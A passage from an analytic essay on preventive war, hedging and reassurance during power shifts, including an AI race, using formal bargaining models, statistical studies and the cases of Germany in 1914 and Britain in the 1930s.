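If the shift is certain, hedging beats the 0.2 from attacking as long as the average wait for the shift is at least about two years and five months. Hedging can be better even if the hedge takes somewhat longer to build than the average wait, because a shift that arrives at random often comes much later than average. If the hedge might not work even when complete, the state has to multiply the chance that it is ready in time by the chance that it works. If those chances are 74 percent and 50 percent, the result is 37 percent, which is still above the threshold.

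If the shift has only a 50 percent chance of happening, hedging is better than attacking in every row. In the two-year case, hedging is worth about 0.46, but waiting without a hedge is worth about 0.45, so most of the value comes from the chance that the shift never happens. If the average wait is one year, the state does better to wait without a hedge than to spend resources on one that will almost certainly be late. In these cases an attack is unnecessary mainly because the shift may never come, rather than because of the hedge, so attacking could become the better choice if new intelligence showed that the shift was coming. In the two-year case, a state that hedges should still attack once it is more than about 94 percent sure that the shift is coming.

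The effect of uncertainty about the date also depends on how far away the shift is. If the state knew the shift would come in exactly two years, it could not finish a three-year hedge in time, so not knowing the date gives hedging some chance of success. With a shift known to be exactly ten years away, the hedge would certainly be ready, and uncertainty about the date creates a 26 percent risk that it will be too late. An assessor who relies on a single best guess for the date will therefore be too pessimistic about hedging against a near shift and too optimistic about a distant one.

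### The value of keeping the option to attack

A state can wait and still attack later, but it cannot undo a war once it has attacked. Waiting is therefore worth more if the state expects to learn something useful in the meantime.

Suppose an unhedged state is 90 percent sure that the shift is coming. If it had to make a final decision now, it would attack, because attacking is worth 0.2 and waiting only about 0.17. Now suppose that in a year it will learn whether the shift is real and will still be able to attack. If it waits, it has a 90 percent chance of attacking then and receiving 0.2, and a 10 percent chance of finding no danger and keeping 0.8. Waiting is now worth 0.26, so the state should wait.

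The state should wait to learn more even at some risk that the answer comes too late. Attacking immediately is better only if the chance that the shift arrives within the year, assuming it is real, exceeds about 65 percent. For a state already 99 percent sure that the shift is real, the threshold falls to about 6 percent because it has so little left to learn.

A similar argument applies to leadership changes. PRI (2021) describes Schub's argument that a state is likely to keep the peace when a rival's leader is about to be replaced and nobody knows what the successor will want. A milder successor may make peace easier to keep. If the successor is no better, the weapons the state bought while waiting will still be useful in a later war. The argument holds only if those weapons can keep the balance roughly where it is. If the rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike,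 the state may lose its last chance to act by waiting a year for a better leader.

The option to attack later can also make a doubtful hedge worthwhile. When the shift is certain and the average wait is two years, hedging is worth only 0.16. But suppose that clear signs would appear shortly before the shift, in time for the state to attack if its hedge was not ready. Hedging is then worth about 0.24, more than attacking now. It remains better than attacking now as long as the chance of seeing the signs in time is at least about 45 percent. False alarms would lower the value of this policy and could cause a mistaken war.

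Leaders can put off an attack only as long as it would still work. The rival may bury its facilities or finish its air defences well before the shift is complete. The attacker may lose the use of an ally's bases, or its own forces may decline. If leaders expect to lose the ability to stop the rival's programme soon for any of these reasons, they may attack while the programme is still far from success.

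By this standard, the case for invading Iraq in March 2003 was weak. UN inspectors had returned in November 2002 and had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Because an Iraqi bomb was thought to be at least five years away and Iraq's army was still weak, American leaders had time to learn more. They could reply that containment was becoming harder to sustain, but that argument concerned the burden of keeping up the pressure, not an approaching Iraqi bomb.

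The Soviet case was more dangerous for a state that relied on warning. Moscow delayed its first test until it had enough material for additional bombs, because it knew it would be vulnerable just after revealing the first one. By the time the United States detected the test in September 1949, it had lost its best chance to stop the programme. An assessor should therefore ask what sign leaders are waiting for and whether it would appear while an attack could still be useful. If it would appear only afterwards, waiting for it amounts to deciding not to attack, and leaders who realise this late may act in haste.

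## Checking how the rival will respond to hedging

The calculations so far leave out the rival's response to the hedge. The rival could attack before the hedge is ready, mistake the work for preparation to attack, or spend money on defeating the hedge. It could also reassure the declining state, which might then need less protection.

### When it pays to strike first

Some weapons are far more useful to the side that strikes first. Bombers parked in the open could wreck an enemy's airfields but would probably not survive if the enemy attacked first. A state that buys such weapons as a hedge can make war more likely even if neither side wants one.

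Powell gives a condition for when this advantage rules out a stable bargain. Suppose that state A would normally win with probability p, that attacking first raises either state's chance by f, and that waiting to be attacked lowers it by f. (In the earlier formula for the cost of arming, f stood for the whole gap between attacking and being attacked, which is 2f here.) By attacking first, A can expect (p + f)(1 − d) and B can expect (1 − p + f)(1 − d). If these two amounts add up to more than 1, no division can satisfy both states. That happens when

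2f(1 − d) > d.

If two states are equally strong and a war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, whether they can agree on a peaceful division depends on f. When f is 0.15, each state has a 0.65 chance of winning by attacking first, which is worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. Both want at least 0.52, but there is only 1 to divide. When f is 0.10, attacking first is worth 0.48 to each, so both would accept an even split. A division acceptable to both exists only if f is no higher than 0.125.

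Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another kind of power shift. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its adversary the chance to strike first, which lowers its own probability of winning by 2f. The limit on 2f is therefore d / (1 − d), the same as the limit on D for a preventive war. Both states would gain from a promise not to strike first, but neither can be sure the other will keep it.

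In the nuclear example, a war would destroy 0.6 of the stakes. If it destroyed that much no matter who struck first, no value of f would be large enough to block a bargain. But a disarming strike also protects the attacker from retaliation. Suppose each of two equal states could strike first and have a 0.7 chance of winning a war that destroyed only 0.25 of the stakes. Each could then expect about 0.53 from striking first, so neither would accept an even split. An assessor should therefore ask both how much a first strike would improve the attacker's odds and how much damage it would spare the attacker.

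### How a hedge can look like preparation to attack

A smaller first-strike advantage allows a bargain but makes the states more sensitive to suspicion. Suppose the two equal states have agreed on an even split and a war would destroy a fifth of the stakes. The table shows how likely the rival must think an attack is before it prefers to strike first.

| Advantage of attacking first (f) | Value of attacking first | Value if the other side attacks first | Suspicion that justifies striking first |
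|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | none is enough |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 43% |
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 11% |
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.30 | any |

Now suppose that f is 0.10 and the rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an attack. It then sees the other state disperse its bombers and send extra submarines to sea. Suppose a state planning an attack would do this nine times in ten, to protect its forces from retaliation, and a state that only wanted to be safer would do it three times in ten. The rival should raise its estimate to 25 percent, which gives it reason to strike first. If the other state had instead buried its communication cables, which both kinds of state might be equally likely to do, the estimate would have stayed at 10 percent.

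For each measure, an assessor should ask how much more likely a state would be to take it if it were planning to attack. The answer depends partly on timing. The rival learns little from submarines that leave port on a regular schedule, but the same departures during a crisis could alarm it.

A rival can be dangerous even if it does not want war. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that better prospects for a nuclear first strike would lead to a premeditated attack, because the operation would be very complex and nobody could test it in advance. He thinks the greater risk comes from mutual fear in an intense crisis or at the start of a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that fears of a first strike, even unjustified ones, might make states quick to strike.

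### Why forces that can wait are safer

A good hedge lowers f, because a state that can absorb a first strike gains little by launching one. Hidden submarines, buried command posts and spare communication lines all have this effect. They also give the rival less reason to strike, since it would still face retaliation.

Other measures work only if leaders act quickly. Under launch on warning, for example, a state fires its missiles when its sensors detect what appears to be an incoming attack. The missiles are as vulnerable as before, and leaders have only minutes to decide whether the warning is real.

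Even a small chance of error each year can greatly reduce a hedge's value. In the nuclear example, a hedge that costs 0.05 and is certain to work is worth 0.57 to the declining state. If it also carries a 1 percent chance each year of a mistaken launch that would leave the state with nothing, its value falls to about 0.29, assuming the state gives each year 1 percent less weight than the year before. With a 0.1 percent chance, it falls to about 0.52. A mistaken launch would also hurt the rival, which has another reason to strike first in a crisis if it knows the declining state might fire in haste.

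*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* warns that automated nuclear launch may appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Automated retaliation can relieve leaders of the need to decide quickly, because their deaths would no longer prevent a response. But an adversary might manipulate the AI that controls it, and the AI might miss context that a person would understand.

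### Attacking before the hedge is finished

The rival's incentive to interrupt the work depends on whether the power shift has already happened. In the nuclear example, the rival should wait before the shift, because it can expect 0.38 once the hedge is finished but only 0.2 from a war. After the shift, it could get about 0.90 by attacking while the hedge is incomplete and still only 0.38 by waiting, so it should attack or threaten to attack unless the work stops.

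The declining state can reduce this danger by offering better terms. If the two states will evenly split what they save by avoiding war, the rival can expect 0.68 after the hedge is complete. The rival should then wait as long as the unfinished hedge already has more than about a 43 percent chance of working. The declining state would keep 0.32 before paying for the hedge, which is more than the 0.2 it could have expected from attacking before the shift.

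The order of construction matters for the same reason. Each submarine on patrol adds some protection immediately, while a tunnel network may provide none until it is almost complete. Secrecy can also protect unfinished work, but the state has to reveal enough to change the rival's estimate without revealing where to strike.

### Countermeasures that raise the price

A rival that leaves the hedge alone while it is being built may later try to defeat it with better sensors or more accurate weapons, which would force the declining state to keep improving it. The table shows how much this could matter if the shift has arrived, the hedge initially costs 0.05 a year, and the state can keep it working by spending more each year. The state weights each year 1 percent less than the year before, and it abandons the hedge once the hedge costs more than the 0.52 it saves.

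| Yearly growth in the cost | Years until the state gives up | Value of hedging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | it never does | 0.57 |
| 3% | 80 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 49 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 25 | 0.17 |

If the state could foresee this before the shift, it would prefer to attack if the cost of hedging grew by more than about 7 percent a year. Less patient leaders would accept faster growth. If they gave each year 5 percent less weight than the one before, hedging would be worth about 0.36 even if its cost grew by 10 percent a year. A patient government may therefore be more likely to attack in a long contest of this kind.

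The rival's countermeasures may cost more than the hedge. Suppose the rival builds defences against the declining state's missiles. Fearon points out that decoys are a cheap way to make missile defence much harder, and that an attacker can add missiles whose paths change unpredictably. The defender must then tell the real warheads from the decoys. If each improvement costs the declining state less than it costs the rival to counter, the rival has a reason to stop.

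Some inexpensive responses to hedging are dangerous. Fearon expects that a nearly perfect missile defence would strongly encourage a state's rivals to find other ways to deliver nuclear weapons, such as smuggling small devices into the enemy's country or releasing underwater drones near its ports. A state could place such weapons in advance purely to preserve its ability to retaliate, but an enemy that found one would find it hard to believe that this was their only purpose.

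### Whether the rising state can show good intentions

The rising state also wants to avoid a preventive attack. It could limit its own growth, as Chadefaux proposed, or keep growing and try to show that it will not abuse its power. Yoder's *The Uncertainty of Decline* describes the conventional view that such gestures prove little, because a hostile state has every reason to appear friendly until it is strong.

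*Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder, 2019) finds that hedging can make those gestures more believable. Yoder uses "hedging" to mean limited containment short of war, a broader meaning than the one used here. If the declining state dropped its guard whenever its rival cooperated, a hostile rival would gain a great deal by pretending to be friendly. Continued containment reduces that gain, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In his model, this evidence is enough to prevent war between states with compatible goals, even during large power shifts. Preventive war remains possible when the declining state knows that its goals conflict with its rival's.

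Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, reach a similar result with a model in which the rising state chooses how far to challenge the existing order, which determines how large the shift will be. The declining state can do nothing, take limited action or go to war. Having the option of limited action rules out war in the model and lets the rising state show its preferences by holding back.

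These results support measures that lower the rewards of pretending. They support sabotage less strongly, because a real government may not know where its rival draws the line between limited conflict and war. Hardening data centres or hiding missiles is less likely to cross that line, but it also does less to slow the rival.

### Committing to restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider two main ways the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

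A state can send costly signals, which reveal its intentions or change its incentives. It can spend money now, commit itself to future spending, accept a penalty for breaking its word, or put up a deposit that it recovers only if it behaves as promised. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, that the United States could keep AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment.

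The other approach is a "foreclosure guarantee", which removes the option of overpowering others. For example, AI systems could lack the dangerous capabilities, or refuse to use them even when the operator asks. Weapons could be designed to fire only in response to an attack.

Patell and Guest identify two problems that make signals hard to believe. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that has become much richer and stronger. A restrained government may also change its aims or lose office before its state gains the advantage.

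Their formal appendix shows how the first problem affects a public commitment. The game has three stages:

1. State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but state B does not. A makes a commitment and will pay a penalty m if it breaks it.
2. B decides whether to attack. An attack costs each state c.
3. If B does not attack, A gains overwhelming power. If A uses it against B, B loses V_B, which is more than c. An aggressive A gains V_D but pays m, while a restrained A gains nothing and still pays m.

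In this notation, the earlier condition that the penalty must at least match the gain from breaking the commitment is m ≥ V_D. Suppose A has promised an even split but could take everything. V_D is then 0.5, so the penalty must be worth at least half of everything in dispute, every year. Damage to A's reputation is unlikely to hurt it that much. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other governments would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them.

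Spending money in advance works even less well, because the expense is the same whether or not A later keeps its word. An aggressive state would spend the money too, since it gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack.

For the second problem, let P be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before the advantage arrives. B should refrain from attacking only if

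P ≤ c / V_B.

Suppose an even split is worth 0.5 to B, a war now is worth 0.2, and domination by A is worth 0. Then c is 0.3 and V_B is 0.5, so B can accept up to a 60 percent chance that A will turn aggressive. If a war now would destroy only a fifth of the stakes, attacking is worth 0.4 and the limit falls to 20 percent. Both limits assume that an aggressive government in A would break the commitment. A penalty large enough to restrain such a government would still work after a change of leadership, unless the new leaders valued domination more than expected when the penalty was set.

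Foreclosure guarantees do not need a sufficient penalty, but they are harder to build and check. AI developers cannot yet make their systems refuse every forbidden request. A rival would need to know that the declared systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Even an AI system that refused to design weapons might make discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help develop a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest also warn that some visible safeguards, such as special rules for weapons developed with AI, might increase alarm by suggesting that these weapons are close.

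### Why strong states are hard to believe

A survey experiment supports the concern about power. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, asked Americans about an imaginary dispute in which China demanded a concession. Respondents trusted China's assurances less when China was more powerful and more when it had a reputation for restraint. On the study's scale, the estimated effect of power ranged from −0.18 to −0.28, and that of reputation from 0.29 to 0.35. A reputation for restraint might therefore offset greater power, at least for the differences described in the experiment. However, the respondents were members of the public, not government leaders, and no country has a record of how it behaves with an overwhelming AI advantage.

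A rising state that threatens severe retaliation for any attack may make its rival more afraid of what it will do once it is stronger. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly describes a similar "assurance dilemma" in which a state's promises not to punish become less believable as its threats become more so. A state that fears punishment whatever it does has little reason to comply. He illustrates the dilemma with efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran.

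### Three ways to avert an attack on AI development

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND sorts the measures that could prevent an attack on AI development into three approaches.

- **Protect and preempt.** A state can defend, hide, harden or duplicate its facilities so that an attack is unlikely to succeed. It pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. This approach can also include striking the rival's means of attack, which could itself start a war.
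- **Threaten and respond.** A state can threaten retaliation severe enough to outweigh the gains from an attack. This may be cheaper for a country that already has powerful forces. The threat is less believable against small acts of sabotage, and it fails if the attacker expects to remain unidentified.
- **Reassure and reward.** A state can make peace more attractive by sharing technology, being more open or accepting some vulnerability itself. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

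The approaches can undermine one another. A state cannot fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Sharing technology may reduce hostility but make the rival more capable. Forces that can retaliate can usually also attack first.

Mueller finds some measures that avoid most of these conflicts. Spare capacity and better physical protection add little offensive power, though they may make AI development less efficient. Being able to identify who carried out a covert attack also strengthens deterrence without threatening a state that does not plan one. These measures are good first choices for a hedge because they reduce the chance of a successful attack without giving the rival much reason to strike first.

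He also recommends that the leading state avoid exaggerating what advanced AI could do for its military. Governments can follow that advice more easily than companies, which have an incentive to make large promises to investors, so a rival may react to company claims that the government does not believe.

### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to mutual threats of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and show restraint in using new AI capabilities. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI programmes, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its AI infrastructure and wider society more resilient. Resilience is central to the proposal, as it is to RAND's Rideout strategy.

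Mazarr recognises that the promises alone would not remove the motive for preventive war. The other measures help by reducing what either state could gain by breaking its promises. Better intelligence could also correct a false alarm, but like inspections, it could confirm a real threat.

Continued investment raises a similar problem. Two states can both avoid falling decisively behind if they accept rough equality. But each may see the other's effort to stay level as an attempt to pull ahead, especially when neither can measure the gap.

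The proposal depends on AI progress being gradual and uneven, as Mazarr expects, which would leave time to repair weaknesses and negotiate. He accepts that the situation could change if either state saw one profound threshold ahead.

### When the feared advantage is overwhelming

Reassurance is weakest if the rival is certain that a state will gain overwhelming power and that the state wants to use it. Patell and Guest think a believable commitment might then require technical breakthroughs as well as major political effort. They are more hopeful if the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the state will obtain it, or that the state would use it to destroy others.

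Suppose the rival puts each of these three at 80 percent, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance of disaster is then about 51 percent, below the 60 percent limit in the earlier example, so the rival should not attack. If war looked less destructive and the limit were 20 percent, it should attack. Reassurance could still keep the peace by lowering the third estimate to 30 percent, which would bring the overall chance down to about 19 percent. The rival does not have to trust the state completely, and the assurance has to last only until the rival can catch up or protect itself.

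A hedge helps by reducing the gain from breaking a promise. Suppose the rising state in the nuclear example has promised an even split. The table shows how large a penalty would be needed to make it keep that promise after the shift.

| Chance that the declining state's hedge works | What the rising state could expect from war | Penalty needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 29% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
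| 50% | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 77% | 0.50 | none |

A hedge that would fail half the time still cuts the necessary penalty by about two-thirds. A rising state that wants to reassure its rival therefore has reason to tolerate the rival's protective measures, and perhaps to help with some of them. If it promises restraint but tries to defeat every hedge, the rival should give more weight to the countermeasures than to the promise.

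An advantage large enough to defeat the hedge would bring the necessary penalty back to 0.40, and it might also let the rising state escape the penalty, for instance by recovering its deposited chips by force. Any penalty or guarantee would therefore have to be in place before the rising state gained the advantage and remain effective afterwards. If the declining state doubts that this is possible, it will judge the promise by how likely the rising state is to gain the advantage.

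## Checking the judgement against what declining states have done

Most great powers that have fallen behind since 1870 cut their commitments and did not attack. In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) compared eighteen cases of "acute relative decline", in which a great power lost its place in the ranking by share of world economic output and did not regain it for at least five years. International Security's policy brief on the study, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, reports that eleven to fifteen of the declining states (61 to 83 percent) retrenched, meaning they reduced their foreign commitments to fit their shrinking means. War broke out close to the change of rank in only one to four cases (6 to 22 percent).

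### What the declining powers did

Declining powers were 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Their military spending grew by 2.2 percent over five years, compared with 8.4 percent for other great powers. States in steep decline signed about twice as many new alliance agreements as the average great power. States that declined faster also cut back more.

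That last result seems to contradict Levy, who expects a fast shift in power to make force more likely. The two may be describing different kinds of shift. A state that slips from third to fourth in economic output may be no easier to invade than before, so it can adjust quickly and safely. But cutting commitments will not protect a state whose rival is about to gain a weapon that could disarm it.

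Retrenchment also differs from hedging, because these states mostly saved money and relied more on allies, and did not pay for extra protection. The study is therefore good evidence that declining powers seldom attack, but weak evidence that they hedge instead.

Six of the fifteen declining states that retrenched later regained their old rank. None of the states that didn't retrench recovered, but there may have been only three of them. Even if each had the same 40 percent chance of recovering as the states that retrenched, there would be about a 22 percent chance that none of the three did.

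Democracies and autocracies retrenched about equally often. This suggests that declining autocracies usually have alternatives to preventive war and take them. It does not refute Schweller's claim that only authoritarian states start preventive wars, because a state that does not retrench may still stay at peace.

Parent goes further in remarks published by the University of Notre Dame, calling decline "one of the biggest causes of peace". The figures support a narrower conclusion, because they cover only countries that lost economic rank. Leaders can fear decline long before their country loses rank, or even if it never does.

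In *Decline or Renewal?*, Zelikow (2019) makes this criticism while reviewing MacDonald and Parent's later book, which has sixteen cases. He accepts their main argument but not their reliance on GDP. By their measure, China did not decline during the Great Leap Forward, when tens of millions starved, and the United States has never declined. Their method also leaves out Germany's fear of Russia before 1914. Zelikow would prefer to collect occasions when leaders seriously debated their country's decline, including American discussions of preventive war between 1949 and 1954. MacDonald and Parent had already answered criticism of their measure in an exchange with Thompson, Haynes and colleagues (2012), in *Correspondence*, arguing that GDP is objective and that the alternatives do not work across all periods and countries.

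Someone who codes debates about decline may notice the ones that came before wars more readily than the ones that didn't. Measuring decline by GDP avoids that bias but misses much of what frightens governments. The range of 6 to 22 percent is a reasonable starting estimate for a great power that faces ordinary economic overtaking, but it is probably too low for one that expects to lose its ability to defend itself.

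### Why the statistical studies disagree

Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, found that the preventive motive is often present when states go to war but has no consistent effect on the probability of war. These findings are compatible. For example, if a state is declining relative to its rival before 60 percent of wars, but also in 60 percent of peaceful years, decline is common before wars but doesn't help predict them.

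Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that the theory concerns what leaders expect, so a measure of present power cannot test it properly. They built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts to stand in for leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it.

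Even if an expected shift in power raises the risk of war, the risk can stay small, because war between any particular pair of states is rare. If the risk for one pair were 1 in 1,000 a year, doubling it would still leave a 998 in 1,000 chance of peace that year. An assessor should start with the pair's baseline risk and raise it if a shift is expected.

Much of the disagreement comes from measurement. Levy argues that statistical work such as Lemke's should use separate military, economic and demographic indicators, because a single index combines things that leaders fear separately. In the mid-1930s, for example, France worried most about the German army and Britain about the German air force. A single index also misses sudden jumps in strength.

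A poor measure can hide a real effect. Suppose that 400 of 1,600 cases involve a genuine fear of decline, and that this fear raises the risk of war from 1 percent to 3 percent. Suppose also that an index detects only half of the genuine cases and wrongly flags a quarter of the rest. The results would look like this:

| | Cases | Expected wars | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index shows a preventive motive | 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
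| Index shows none | 1,100 | 15 | 1.4% |

A threefold difference has shrunk to almost nothing, and with only 24 wars in the data, what remains could easily be due to chance. Lemke's result is therefore weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears. Bell and Johnson's measure is closer to what the theory requires but has a similar limit, because a forecast from past data may differ from what frightened leaders believed.

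*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) extends Lemke's data on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992 and finds that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. In its model, the most dangerous power shifts are less probable but more extreme. A forecast built on normal years is least likely to predict these shifts.

### An experiment with power shifts

Historical data cannot show what the same leaders would have done if the shift had been smaller. A laboratory can vary the shift and leave everything else alone. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had students in Nanjing play a bargaining game for money. It worked as follows:

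1. A rising player and a declining player have 10 tokens to divide in each of two stages.
2. In the first stage the rising player offers a split, and the declining player accepts or fights.
3. A fight costs each player 5 tokens, and the winner takes all 20 tokens from both stages. The declining player has a 0.8 chance of winning.
4. If the declining player accepts, the rising player makes a second offer. The declining player can still fight, but now has only a 0.3 chance of winning.

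Fighting at once is worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player (0.8 × 20 − 5). The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, so theory predicts an attack every time. If the declining player's first chance of winning is 0.7, fighting is worth only 9 tokens, and theory predicts peace every time. The students did neither:

| Version of the game | Prediction | Share of games with an early attack |
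|---|---|---|
| Larger shift (0.8 to 0.3) | Attack | 57% |
| Smaller shift (0.7 to 0.3) | Peace | 41% |
| Larger shift, and the rising player's second offer is binding | Peace | 44% |
| Larger shift, and the players can exchange messages first | Attack | 29% |
| Larger shift, and the same two people play all 20 rounds | Attack | 37% |
| Larger shift, and a fight costs each player 9 tokens | Peace | 27% |
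| Larger shift, and a fight costs each player 1 token | Attack | 72% |

The theory correctly predicted whether shift size, commitment and the cost of fighting would make attacks more or less likely, but not by how much. The cost of fighting had the largest effect, partly because Abbink and colleagues varied it much more than the size of the shift. When fighting was expensive and the rising player offered all 10 tokens at first, the declining player attacked only 8 percent of the time.

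Being able to make a binding promise helped less than it should have. In 42 percent of games the rising player promised less than the 11 tokens that would have made peace worthwhile, and attacks were common after those offers. Exchanging messages helped more, even though the messages weren't binding. Without messages, declining players rejected a first offer of 5 tokens 66 percent of the time. After two minutes of messages, they rejected it 31 percent of the time, apparently because many pairs had agreed on 5 tokens now and 5 later.

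How students play for about ten dollars is a poor guide to how a cabinet decides on war. The declining player also had no way to buy protection, so the game cannot show how often people would choose it. But the results suggest that an attack becomes more likely at the thresholds in the formulas, though some people will attack below them and many will not attack above them.

### Germany in 1914

Germany's position in 1914 was partly the result of Russia's successful retrenchment. After defeat by Japan and a revolution in 1905, Russia gave up its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and strengthened its alliance with France. Zelikow describes a quick recovery that allowed Russia to begin a large military programme by 1912, due to finish in 1917. Russia had backed down in one Balkan crisis after another since 1908, but its leaders now felt able to stand firm.

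On 7 July 1914, soon after Germany had promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg discussed the situation with his aide Kurt Riezler, whose diary records "Russia's military power growing rapidly" and a steadily weakening Austria. Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that in spring 1914 Moltke had urged a preventive war before Russia finished arming, which would take two or three years.

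Scholars disagree about how far this fear shaped the decision. Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that Germany was the strongest military power in Europe, expected Russia to overtake it, and deliberately brought on a general war while it could still win. He reads Bethmann's late appeals to Vienna for restraint as an effort to make Russia look responsible for the war. Zelikow thinks that in early July Bethmann was trying, "not very thoughtfully", to support an ally rather than planning a preventive war. Fearon's account, in which German leaders at first hoped Russia would give way, is closer to Zelikow's.

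A Russian retreat would have been the clearest test. German leaders would have been disappointed by it and might have looked for another pretext if Copeland is right, but would have welcomed it if Zelikow is right. Russia did not retreat, so the evidence has to come from private papers, which are hard to use because Jagow wrote after the war and some historians suspect that Riezler revised his entries for July 1914. Copeland's case for a deliberate plan is therefore less certain than the more modest claim that fear of 1917 made German leaders more willing to risk war.

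Germany did have ways to protect itself. It trained a smaller share of its young men than France did, and a 1913 law had already added more than 100,000 soldiers to the peacetime army. It could have trained more men within two or three years, roughly the time it thought it had. It could also have planned to fight defensively, both on its short, fortified border with France and in the east. The obstacles were partly political. The 1913 law had required a special tax on wealth, and conservative officers did not want more middle-class officers and socialist recruits.

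A larger obstacle was the generals' belief that Germany would soon be indefensible. They believed this because faster Russian mobilisation threatened their plan to defeat France within weeks and then turn east before Russia had fully mobilised. The war suggested they were wrong, since machine guns, barbed wire and trenches repeatedly stopped larger attacking armies, and Germany fought on two fronts for more than three years before Russia left the war. This does not prove that a defensive plan would have worked, because Russia would have been stronger in 1917 if peace had lasted. But German leaders judged their position by whether they could still win a two-front war, and a hedge only had to prevent defeat.

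Even a good German defence would have left Austria-Hungary exposed, because fortresses could not stop Russia from encouraging Serbia or hold the empire's nationalities together. Defence was a usable alternative to war if German leaders mainly feared an invasion, but as a hedge it protected too little of what they cared about if they mainly feared losing their only reliable great-power ally.

### Britain in the 1930s

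Britain had a strong reason to fear Germany's growth in the 1930s and chose to make concessions. In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue that this policy, appeasement, was mainly meant to gain time to rearm or find allies. They distinguish that purpose from calming a lesser threat to concentrate on a greater one, and from trying to satisfy the adversary, which many people remember as Britain's naive aim with Hitler. On their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected that they might only be delaying a war. These leaders believed that the balance had already moved in Germany's favour by the Rhineland crisis of March 1936, but that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade.

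That belief left little reason to attack. German leaders in 1914 thought their chances were good but getting worse, whereas British leaders in 1936 thought theirs were poor but would improve. Levy also reports Scott Silverstone's argument that British and French leaders feared that even a successful attack would divide opinion at home and leave Europe with an unstable order that few people regarded as legitimate.

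Britain feared bombing most, and radar and modern fighters proved an effective hedge against it. British scientists showed in February 1935 that radio waves could detect an aircraft, and by September 1939 about twenty radar stations watched the southern and eastern coasts. The Hurricane, a modern fighter, entered service in December 1937, the month the government shifted its priority from bombers towards fighters. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, only a handful of squadrons had modern fighters. The whole system took more than four years to build, and Britain would have had little of it if war had come a year earlier. In the summer of 1940, the system kept the German air force from winning control of the sky over southern England.

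Britain's hedge did not protect anyone else. At Munich, Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications, and in March 1939 Germany seized the rest of the Czech lands, including their arms factories. German divisions used Czech tanks when they invaded France in 1940. Delay made Britain harder to defeat but also helped Germany overrun the continent. Anyone who recommends delay has to estimate what the rival will do in that time.

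The buying-time account has critics, including the historians and political scientists who debated it with Ripsman and Levy in *Correspondence* (Barros, Imlay and colleagues, 2009). It also conflicts with Powell's view that Britain moved towards war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted, since leaders who had understood him from the start would have had less to learn. Until March 1938 the government tried to rearm without disrupting ordinary trade, which is odd for a country that was certain of war. But the Treasury had a reason for caution, because Britain expected to win a long war through its economic strength and did not want to exhaust itself beforehand. Most likely, ministers disagreed and some hoped to avoid the war they were preparing for.

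Britain's military preparations matter more to an assessor than each minister's hopes, because fighters and radar made waiting safer whether or not war was coming. In the nuclear age, states that feared a disarming strike mostly made a similar choice, spending money on forces that could survive one. The best-known preventive attacks, on nuclear programmes and on Iraq in 2003, were against states that had no nuclear weapons.

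### Attacks that left no record

Wars produce archives, memoirs and official inquiries, while a proposal to attack that a cabinet quickly rejects may leave only a line in the minutes, or nothing. Historians have studied July 1914 almost hour by hour, partly because governments later published thousands of documents to argue about who was to blame. Governments didn't have that reason to publish their papers on crises that ended quietly.

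Estimates of how often declining states attack can be much too high if rejected attacks leave fewer records than wars do. Suppose leaders seriously considered a preventive attack on 24 occasions and carried it out on 4. If every war left a record but only a quarter of the rejected attacks did, a researcher would find 4 wars and 5 rejections. The apparent rate of attack would be 44 percent, when the true rate was 17 percent.

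This may help explain why counts differ so widely. In *Destined for War* (2017), which Abbink and colleagues cite, Graham Allison found war in 12 of 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. MacDonald and Parent found it in at most 4 of 18. Allison looked for major rivalries, and those that ended in war are easier to notice. MacDonald and Parent used a fixed economic rule, which also picks up changes of rank that alarmed nobody. The rate at which frightened states attack, which neither study measured, probably lies between the two figures.

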